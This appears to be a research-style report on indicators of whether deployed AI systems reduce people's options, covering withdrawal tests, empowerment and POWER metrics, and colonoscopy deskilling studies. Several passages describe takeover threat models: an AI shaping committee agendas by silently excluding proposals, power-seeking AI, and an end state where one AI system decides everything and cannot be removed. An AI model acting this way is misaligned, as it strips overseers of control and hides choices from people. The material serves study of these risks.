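# Measuring whether deployed AI systems reduce people's options

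## What it means to lose options, and what an indicator must show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft letters, write software, answer medical questions and sort job applications. They let many people do things they couldn't do before, but they may also reduce people's options. A worker may lose a skill after the system takes over the task, a company may find its supplier too expensive to leave, and an office may dismiss the staff who knew how to do the job by hand. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance have therefore begun to look for indicators, meaning quantities measured repeatedly to see whether people's options are growing or shrinking.

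Much of the demand for such indicators goes back to *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose influence gradually, without an AI system suddenly seizing control. Businesses, governments and audiences would replace human work and judgement step by step, each time because the machine was cheaper or better. As people did less of the work of running the economy, culture and the state, they would have less say over all of them. The loss would be easy to miss because no single step need look alarming, and Kulveit and colleagues called for metrics that could track it.

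*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, found no widely accepted metrics for the loss of human agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists human autonomy among the things that AI puts at risk and describes the danger as an effect on people's "ability to make informed choices and act on them". The evidence it cites for this risk is early and mostly concerns weaker critical thinking and too much trust in AI output.

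### What counts as an option

An option is something a person or organisation could actually do or get if they chose to, given their skills, the cost and their access. A formal right is not enough. Someone who has the right to ask for a human review of an automated benefits decision has no real option if the review takes a year and their rent is due this week. People also need to know how to use what they have. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, gives the example of an AI that hands a person a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, so the person formally has enormous power but can do almost nothing with it.

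The same post discusses people who "rubber-stamp" AI decisions. An official may have full authority to reject what the system recommends and never use it. The post suggests testing whether that authority is real by sending the official some cases that ought to be rejected and counting how many the official approves.

This view of options is close to the one behind some mathematical work, such as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which starts from human power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. This view is narrower than the worry about gradual disempowerment, because people could in principle gain options in their own lives while humanity as a whole lost its say over where it was going. A reply to the post makes this point with the novels of Iain Banks, whose characters live in great comfort under machines they have no power over. Indicators of options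 therefore cover only part of what Kulveit and colleagues feared, but researchers can measure that part in systems already in use.

### Preference, dependence and loss

Suppose a man has an AI assistant write all his official letters, about forty a year. A usage log would show the same forty letters in at least three different situations. He may write as well as he ever did and prefer to spend his evenings on something else. He may be able to go back to writing his own letters, but only after some practice, a few bad letters and perhaps a missed deadline, so he keeps putting it off. Or he may be unable to go back at all, because he has permanently lost the ability or because the tax office has closed every channel except one that requires an assistant.

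If someone who writes letters with an AI assistant merely prefers it, he has lost nothing. If he could not stop using it without serious loss, he depends on it. If nothing within his means would bring back the old way of writing them, he has lost an option. He might use the assistant often in all three cases, so counting his letters can't distinguish them.

The distinction is hard to draw at work. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in which 57 experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

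Most of these people could evidently still program unaided, since they also completed tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. Their reluctance to work without it looks like a preference, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Saving eighteen hours on a task gives them a considerable new option. But if an employer comes to expect the task in two hours, the developer can no longer choose to spend twenty hours on it. A change in a worker's circumstances can therefore remove an option even when the worker is still able to do the task unaided.

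One institutional example is the US Navy, although the technology involved was satellite navigation rather than AI. The Navy's university officer training programme stopped teaching celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in 2000, and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. The Navy brought it back in 2015 because GPS can fail through cyberattack, electrical faults or broken satellites (Arneson 2015, *Charting a New Course*). It could have done so at any time but for years did not. Bringing it back took only three hours of teaching in an existing course, enough for little more than the basics, with a textbook still in print and practice on summer training cruises. An institution that had thrown out the textbooks and lost its last instructors would have needed much longer.

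### Why adoption figures are not enough

The easiest numbers to collect about AI measure adoption, meaning how many people use it, how often, and for what share of their work. METR, for example, mentions that in early 2026 one coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics of AI's influence over important societal functions, with gradual disempowerment explicitly in mind.

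*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them. For example, if everyone had AI write all their code, many would see that as a lot of valuable work done for them. The post recommends adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned, their reports of feeling disempowered, and tests of whether they can still predict what the system will do.

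The objection is sound, but adoption figures are still useful for deciding where to look first. They show how many people would be affected if a system failed or its price doubled, though not what those people could do in response.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, argues that losing a skill does not necessarily disempower a person. Its example is someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. A sailor in that position can reach port more easily than before. According to the paper, the loss matters only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them.

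That is right as long as GPS works, but by autumn 2026 it often failed in some waters. On 1 October, the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued guidance telling the maritime sector to plan for operating without satellite navigation (*MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, Yachting Monthly, 2026). In November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional techniques, and that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was aimed at up to 1,000 ships a day. Some interference feeds the ship a false position rather than just blocking the signal. A captain who can't check that position another way has a mistaken belief about where the ship is, which would count as disempowerment even under Sharma and colleagues' definition.

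The example therefore supports counting a lost skill as a lost option if the replacement may be missing when someone needs it and no other fallback exists. The skill is not always the weak point, however. British government research from 2023 estimated that a seven-day satellite outage would cost the maritime industry £1.5 billion, with £1.31 billion (about 87%) falling on port operations and £183 million on shipping. Teaching captains to use a sextant would do little to reduce the losses at ports.

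### How an option can disappear

Some losses affect people's abilities. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person already had, after AI takes over part of the task. A learner may also fail to acquire a skill because AI did the tasks they would have practiced on, and retraining them then means starting from the beginning. Dependence can arise without any loss of skill, for instance when someone relies on an assistant for company or for reassurance before every decision.

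Other losses come from the market. A customer may stay with a supplier only because leaving would take too much money, time or retraining, or lose too much data, which economists call "lock-in". There may be too few suppliers to choose from. Or there may be many suppliers that all behave alike. For example, a job applicant rejected by one employer's software will gain little from applying to others that use the same model. Researchers call this "outcome homogenisation".

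Workers can also lose options when there are fewer jobs to move to, or when the best job they could get elsewhere, their outside option, gets worse. Their employer then has less reason to bargain with them, even if they never leave. Finally, an institution may become unable to go back to working without a given AI system in a reasonable time, at a reasonable cost or without a serious drop in quality. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess this by asking whether they still have the expertise and institutional knowledge to restore human decision-making.

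These losses make one another worse. A firm whose staff have forgotten the manual process will find it harder to leave its supplier, and a supplier that knows this can raise the price.

### The counterfactual and the withdrawal test

To say that an AI system has taken an option away from people, one has to know what options the same people would have had if the system had never been deployed. This counterfactual differs from the situation before deployment because other things change as well. Staff grow older, schools change their curriculum, and firms cut training budgets for reasons unrelated to AI.

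Nobody can directly observe what options people would have had without the AI, so researchers usually compare people who got it with similar people who did not. They can then run a withdrawal test, taking the AI away and measuring what people can do without it.

The arithmetic takes three numbers. Let *W* be what people can do with the AI, *N* what the same people can do now once someone takes it away, and *C* what they could have done had they never used it. Then:

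*W* − *N* = (*W* − *C*) + (*C* − *N*)

The left-hand side is the drop people notice when the system goes down. On the right, *W* − *C* is what people gained from having the AI, and *C* − *N* is what they lost by relying on it.

A hypothetical bookkeeper closes 50 accounts a month with AI and 28 when the AI is unavailable (*N*), while comparable colleagues who never had it close 35 (*C*). Of the 22-account drop (44%), 15 accounts are the benefit of a useful tool and 7 are a loss of ability. Without the colleagues for comparison, an evaluator couldn't separate the two and might mistake the whole drop for severe damage. *N* can also be higher than *C* if people have learned something lasting from the AI.

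An indicator should therefore include options gained as well as options lost, but it is best to report the two separately because a single net figure would hide the tradeoff between them. For example, whether 15 extra accounts in normal months make up for 7 fewer in an outage depends on how often outages happen and what is at stake when they do.

The interpretation of a withdrawal test depends heavily on the comparison group, as a real experiment shows. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant for the first twelve problems and lost it without warning for the last three. The others worked unaided throughout. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the comparison group solved 74%.

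That gap of 17 percentage points was probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this filter by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the people left in the comparison group were stronger. In a second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with an unaided test. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant.

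How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect existing differences between them.

### Five questions for judging the evidence

Studies of lost options range from 15-minute laboratory tasks to analyses of records from whole industries. The same five questions apply to all of them.

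1. Does the measure capture options, or only use? A count of users or messages does not reveal what anyone could do otherwise.
2. Is there a comparison group? Without one, a drop after withdrawal mixes the usefulness of the tool with the harm from relying on it.
3. How large was the study, and how long did it run? Small samples give unstable results, and short studies cannot detect slow losses or show whether people recover.
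4. Has anyone repeated it, preferably a different team with different people?
5. Does it come from real deployment, where people use AI for their own purposes and bear the consequences?

Few studies do well on all five. Liu and colleagues measured unaided ability, assigned people at random, and repeated their own experiment, with 1,222 participants across three experiments. But the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the participants had no stake in being good at fractions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), by contrast, draws on millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, over eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT. But nobody assigned those students to use AI or avoid it, so its estimate of the effect relies on comparing problems that AI can easily answer with those it cannot, and supervised work with unsupervised work. A finding deserves more confidence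 if it appears in both kinds of study than if it appears in only one.

Comparison groups are also becoming harder to find, because fewer people are willing to work without AI. This makes it harder to establish what they could have done without it. METR's first study, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. In the later study, returning developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considers these figures likely underestimates and a poor guide to the true effect, because the people and tasks with most to gain from AI were missing from the experiment. Organisations that expect to want this comparison later would do well to measure what their staff can do unaided before the system arrives.

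## Formal measures of how many options people have

The simplest way to measure someone's options is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that it is surprisingly hard to justify doing anything else. They compared menus, meaning sets of options open to a person, and proposed three rules for deciding which of two menus offers more freedom:

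- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of the two.
- If two menus gain the same new option, or lose the same old one, their ranking does not change.

Suppose one person can get to work only by bus and another only by train. With one option each, they are equally free. If both can now also walk, they are still equally free. Repeating such steps shows that any two sets of options of the same size offer equal freedom and that a larger set always offers more. Only the number of options matters on this measure, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves called "naive".

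The weak point is the rule that ranks all single-option menus equally. In the literature survey *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) relaxed the other two rules and found that the quality of the options still made no difference, although one could then stop counting after some number of options or treat all menus as equal.

### Worthless and near-identical options

Counting options has two obvious faults. It treats a person who can have only a rotten apple as being as free as one who can have only a good apple. It also counts near-duplicates as separate options, so someone who can choose among ten writing assistants has ten options even if all ten are built on the same model.

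Many people seem to judge freedom by the number of options. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the hospitals open to two hypothetical patients. Each hospital had a percentage score for its staff and another for its comfort. When both patients could choose between two good hospitals and one could also choose a terrible one (20% and 30%), 55% of respondents said that the patient with the extra option had more freedom, but only 25% said that this patient had the better insurance plan. When one patient could choose among three mediocre hospitals and the other had a single excellent one, 68.5% said that the patient with three had more freedom, but 72.5% preferred the plan with the excellent hospital.

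Respondents disagreed about the rule that critics reject. When asked about two patients who each had only one hospital available, with one hospital clearly better than the other, 55% said the patients were equally free and 42% said the patient with the better hospital was freer. The study concerned imaginary patients, so it can't show how people would judge their own losses. But it suggests that an indicator should report the number of options and their quality separately, because people care about both and one can rise while the other falls.

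Economists usually judge a menu of options by its best option alone. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this standard, she is as well off with only engineering open to her as with dozens of careers to choose from. By the same standard, an AI system that removed every option except the one a person currently prefers would leave them no worse off, which is hard to accept if they might later change their mind. Foster therefore considers all the preferences a person might come to have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. This approach cannot rank many pairs of menus.

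The natural way to handle near-duplicates is to measure diversity, so that a new option adds little if it resembles one the person already has. This requires measuring how different two options are. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several proposals that did not rely on people's preferences and showed that each led to an impossibility result, meaning that no ranking could meet all the conditions at once. In practice, evaluators will have to decide what counts as different for their own purpose. Evaluators worried about outages, for instance, could count two assistants as one option if both would fail together.

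### Capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging people's situation by their capabilities, which Foster describes as the real freedoms people have to be and do things they value and have reason to value. Examples include being well nourished and having friends. A person's capability set contains the different lives they could actually lead, which is close to this report's definition of an option.

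Capabilities are hard to measure because they are the lives a person could lead, and the person never leads most of them. The Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed, covers health, education and income. These are mostly things people have achieved, used as a proxy for what they could achieve. Such an index could miss the losses that matter most here, because an accountant who can no longer work without an AI system may be as healthy, educated and well paid as before.

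### Empowerment, measured in bits

Computer scientists arrived at a measure of options from another direction. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings that would not need redesigning for every new case. They defined empowerment as the information capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actions to what it later senses:

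*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is the later state, and *I* is the mutual information between them, which is how much an observer could learn about the action from the later state alone. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. If every button on a machine does the same thing, the observer learns nothing about which button was pressed, and empowerment is zero.

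When each action has a guaranteed result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. Eight outcomes give 3 bits, and four give 2. Two actions with the same result count as one outcome. Because the scale is logarithmic, losing half of one's outcomes always lowers empowerment by one bit, whether the number falls from 1,000 to 500 or from two to one. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. For example, if a person has two buttons and each produces its intended result 90% of the time and the other button's result 10% of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits rather than 1.

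One difficulty is deciding how far ahead to look. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a case in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. It also describes two small worlds that have the same empowerment at every distance, although the agent can choose an intermediate state and a final state independently in only one of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's influence over the whole path rather than only the endpoint, and lets each action depend on what has happened so far.

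A more serious objection is that empowerment does not depend on whether people know what their actions do. If the remote control to the universe mentioned earlier has eight buttons, each leading to a different state of the world, it gives its owner 3 bits of empowerment whether or not the buttons have labels. The mix of actions that achieves the maximum is a mathematical device, and both an introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), and the 2026 paper on goal revelation distinguish it from how the agent will actually behave.

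### POWER and the role of skill

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power, and for that they needed a definition of it. Theirs, which they write in capitals as POWER, is the average over many possible goals of how well an agent could do if it acted perfectly:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here, a goal assigns a reward to each state of the world. *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

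Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, it gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With four states the average is 4/5, and with eight it is 8/9. Going from eight choices to four therefore lowers empowerment by one bit but POWER by only 10%, because someone with four random options will usually still find a good one. The small drop in POWER is reassuring only if the options are roughly interchangeable, since a patient who needs one particular drug gains little from three others.

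The result also depends on which goals are included in the average. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has maximum POWER if the agent's only goal is to be there.

Assuming perfect action causes the same problem as the unlabelled buttons. Some sequence of actions would let anyone pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version in which the agent follows the best plan it knows about. In their example, the world has five possible final states. An agent that knows nothing about how to reach them acts at random and gets an average reward of 1/2 (again with random rewards between 0 and 1). The average rises to 3/4 if the agent knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

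Only the agent's knowledge changed in that world. The same arithmetic in reverse describes deskilling: an agent that forgets how to reach two of the five states drops from 5/6 to 3/4, even though nobody has blocked access to them. This less well-known version is more useful for measuring people's options.

### A power metric for people who make mistakes

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* develops a metric specifically for humans, which an AI system could use to choose its own actions. The paper argues against using empowerment because empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of people attaining goals, does not account for human error, and offers no way to combine the power of several people.

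The new metric starts with *C*, the probability that a person would attain a given goal, discounted for delay. The estimate uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and their beliefs about what others will do. A person's power is then

*I* = log₂ (sum of *C*² over all possible goals)

Squaring gives extra weight to reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The paper allows other exponents above 1 but argues that 2 is a natural choice.

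The remote control shows the difference. If the possible goals are the eight outcomes and the buttons have labels, *C* is 1 for each goal and the owner has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as under empowerment. Without labels, each goal has a probability of 1/8. The squares of these eight probabilities add up to 1/8, so the owner's power is log₂(1/8) = −3 bits. A negative figure means that chance, rather than the person, decides the outcome.

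Under this metric, a longer menu can reduce someone's power. In the paper's model of human error, a person who picks the right option 74% of the time from a menu of eight would pick correctly 53% of the time from 19 options and 17% from 100. Their power would be about 2.1 bits with eight options, 2.4 with 19 and 1.5 with 100, so an assistant that offered them 100 suggestions would leave them with less power than one that offered eight.

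The paper combines the power of several people by giving the most weight to those with the least. Under one setting of its inequality parameter, if four people start with 1 bit of power each and one falls to zero, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss. This weighting is a value judgement, and the paper acknowledges that its aversion to inequality may seem extreme. An ordinary average is also a value judgement, and it would let large gains for some users hide the complete loss of choice for others.

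Choosing which goals to list is still a problem. If an evaluator splits "write a letter" into fifty kinds of letter but enters "see a doctor" only once, letters will dominate the result, which is the problem of near-identical options again. The paper suggests making every possible state of the world a goal. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

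### Options that survive withdrawal

All these measures can rise while people become more dependent on an AI system, because the system's help increases what they can do. In an appendix, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes addressing this by making the AI assume that it might stop working at any step. Plans that leave people helpless without it then score worse.

Suppose a woman has five ways to get her tax return done: do it on paper, use a government website, ask her brother, pay an accountant or visit a local advice office. An AI supplier then introduces a chatbot, a phone assistant and a service that files the return for her. Meanwhile, the advice office closes and her brother forgets how the forms work. A simple count of her options has risen from five to six (5 + 3 − 2), but she would have only three if the supplier withdrew.

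Suppose she would have kept all five options if the AI had never arrived. In the withdrawal test, *W* = 6, *N* = 3 and *C* = 5. If the AI were withdrawn, she would notice a drop of three options. One of these is the net benefit of having the AI, and the other two are options she lost while relying on it. If the evaluator counts the three AI services as one because they fail together, she has only four options even with the AI working, compared with five if it had never arrived.

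One could also weight the two situations by how often they occur. If the supplier is unavailable for a fraction *p* of the time, she has on average 6 − 3*p* options, which is more than five as long as *p* is less than a third. Few suppliers are unavailable that often. But the average would not help her if the outage came in the week that returns were due, and if the supplier withdrew permanently, she would be left with three options.

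Empowerment could miss this loss. If the evaluator records only whether the return gets filed, her five ways of filing all lead to one outcome, and her empowerment is zero bits before, during and after. It would change only if the evaluator also recorded differences she cares about, such as cost or privacy. Having several routes to the same result is valuable mainly because some of them may fail, so a measure of options has to include failures explicitly.

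### Who can settle a group decision

Moon and Boudreaux modelled the choices people make together using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can together settle the outcome, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

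A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, since there are ten ways to pick three of the five members. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over the seats.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

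With one AI member, the humans can still carry a decision if one of them dissents. With two, they must be unanimous to win without an AI vote, because only one of the ten coalitions is all human. With three, the humans cannot win on their own, but the AI members can. The percentage of seats held by humans falls steadily from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40%, so it does not show that the last step gave the AI members control.

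Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems are given seats, as in the table. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the committee shrank to three humans, any two could decide. The share of humans in every coalition would still be 100%, so an evaluator would have to look at the size of the coalitions to notice the change.

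The third way is agenda control, in which the AI system influences which proposals people get to consider. Suppose an assistant screens forty proposals and passes three to a committee of five humans. All ten coalitions are still human, but they can no longer choose any of the other thirty-seven proposals. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle because people would not know about the options that the AI had excluded. Evaluators would need to compare the full list of proposals with the shortlist, because they could not detect the exclusions from the voting rules alone. Nor could they tell from the rules whether a committee approves whatever the AI recommends. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

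The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee would reach it if one AI system gained the authority to decide everything alone. No combination of the other members could then decide anything. A human dictator would fit the same mathematical description, so it matters who is in the last coalition as well as that it is the only one.

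Boudreaux gives three reasons to doubt that people could get out of such a state: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems embedded in many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but they are assumptions about the world that the mathematics of coalitions does not prove.

### The data these measures would need

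| Measure | Data it would need |
|---|---|
| Count of options | An agreed list of options, and evidence of which ones people can really use |
| Diversity | The same list, and a judgement of how different the options are |
| Capabilities | An agreed list of things worth being or doing, and evidence of who could achieve them |
| Empowerment | The probability of each outcome after each possible action |
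| POWER | The same probabilities, a set of goals with weights, and ideally the plans people know about |
| 2026 human power metric | A model of the world, a list of possible goals, and a model of how people act on each goal |
| Coalition metrics | Decision rules, who holds each vote, and who selects the proposals |

Nobody appears to have estimated any of these measures for a real population of AI users. The main obstacle for empowerment, POWER and the human power metric is that they require a model of what would happen after every action a person might take. Such a model is feasible for a small simulated world but not for someone's working life. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves large-scale estimation and tests with human subjects to future work.

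The coalition metrics are easier to calculate where the rules are written down, as in a board or a court. Most decisions in a company follow no formal voting rule, so an evaluator would have to work out from past cases whose agreement was necessary. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" meant to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

Counting the options people still have when the AI is withdrawn would require the least data. An evaluator could choose a dozen tasks that matter to a group of people, ask each person to list the ways they can do each task, and have them try each way with the AI switched off. The trial is necessary because people may list a method that worked for them years ago but no longer does.

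## Whether experienced workers lose skills when AI helps them

The usual indicator of deskilling compares experienced people's unaided performance on a task before and after they start using AI. In the withdrawal test's terms, the later score is *N*, and the earlier score stands in for the counterfactual, *C*. A change in case difficulty or workload between the two measurements can therefore distort the result.

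Most of the measured evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of quality because higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later. AI systems now analyse the video during the examination and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

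### The fall in detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

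The study covered 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the tool. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues also expressed the change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. Before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 226 examinations and none in 569. Afterwards they found one in 145 and none in 503, so the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.73 times what they had been. Adjusting for differences between the doctors and for the patients' age, sex and symptoms gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

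Detection fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, but by only about 4 points and 1 point at the others. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern, since a centre that happens to do unusually well in one period will tend to do worse in the next. But it would explain the fall in the average only if the centres as a group had happened to do unusually well in the autumn. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors. Among the fourteen men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is small enough to be chance, so a few doctors may account for much of the result.

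### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the later period were slightly younger (a median of 59 years against 62), and more of them were men (45% against 38%). Older people and men have more adenomas, so the age difference would lower the number of adenomas expected in the later group and the sex difference would raise it. The statistical adjustment accounted for both, but it divided age only into under 60 and over 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary for specialists, considered such differences between patients a major concern.

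The workload also changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel wall.

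Zhou also points out that the paper does not make clear whether staff randomly assigned the later patients to examinations with or without AI. If staff had steered patients with likely adenomas towards AI days, detection on the other days would have fallen even if the doctors performed no differently. But detection was also low on the AI days, at 25.3%, and was 24.0% across all 1,382 later examinations, so moving patients between days cannot account for the whole fall.

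The figure for AI days is hard to reconcile with a simple story of deskilling. Putting the three rates into the equation for the withdrawal test (*W* = 25.3, *N* = 22.4, *C* = 28.4) gives

2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0

If these figures are taken at face value, the doctors lost 6.0 points of unaided skill, and even with the AI on they did 3.1 points worse than if they had never had it. The 3.1-point difference could be due to chance. If it is real, using AI may have made the doctors worse at something the AI could not make up for, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the true *C* would be below 28.4% and the loss of skill would be smaller than 6.0 points.

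The lack of a significant fall in adenomas per examination or in advanced adenomas is weaker evidence against skill loss than it looks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI affects human work, raises this common objection, calling the results difficult to square with genuine skill loss. But adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% matches the 21% relative fall in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Advanced adenomas were so rare, at about six per 100 examinations, that the study could have missed a change of nearly half.

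### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

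The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The change from the first period to the last was not significant (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six found fewer polyps than before and three found more. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but showed no significant change after it was removed.

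The experienced doctors started at a rate of 28.3%, and the confidence interval extends from a fall to about 23% up to a rise to about 31%. The trial therefore makes a large lasting loss unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Some of the small observed drop probably came from a change in the mix of patients. People returning for checks after earlier polyps or cancer made up 8.0% of the experienced doctors' examinations, down from 11.4%, and about half of these people had a polyp.

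This trial might miss deskilling among experts because they may have had little reason to rely on the AI. It did not measurably help the experienced doctors while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less willing to use it effectively.

### How far the two studies conflict

The results conflict less than the headlines "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest. Their confidence intervals overlap, and a rough test of the difference between the odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. Both results are compatible with, for example, a fall from 28% to 24%.

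The studies also counted different things. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which most of the benefit of AI in colonoscopy came from adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors stopped looking carefully for the smallest growths because the AI usually catches them, the Polish measure would show the change and the Norwegian one would mostly miss it. Such a loss would matter less to patients than missing larger growths, since very small polyps rarely become cancerous.

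Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations on days between those when they used AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI was no longer available, on average about four months after their examinations with it. Deskilling might therefore wear off when people go back to working alone.

A Japanese study casts some doubt on that explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) examined a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar, and tracked detection over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary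 on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

The study covered a single hospital, and developers of the AI system were on the study team, as the accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, acknowledges. A steady detection rate can also hide changes in what doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a drawback of using the tool rather than a loss of skill. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between them could also explain the results.

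| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 53 |
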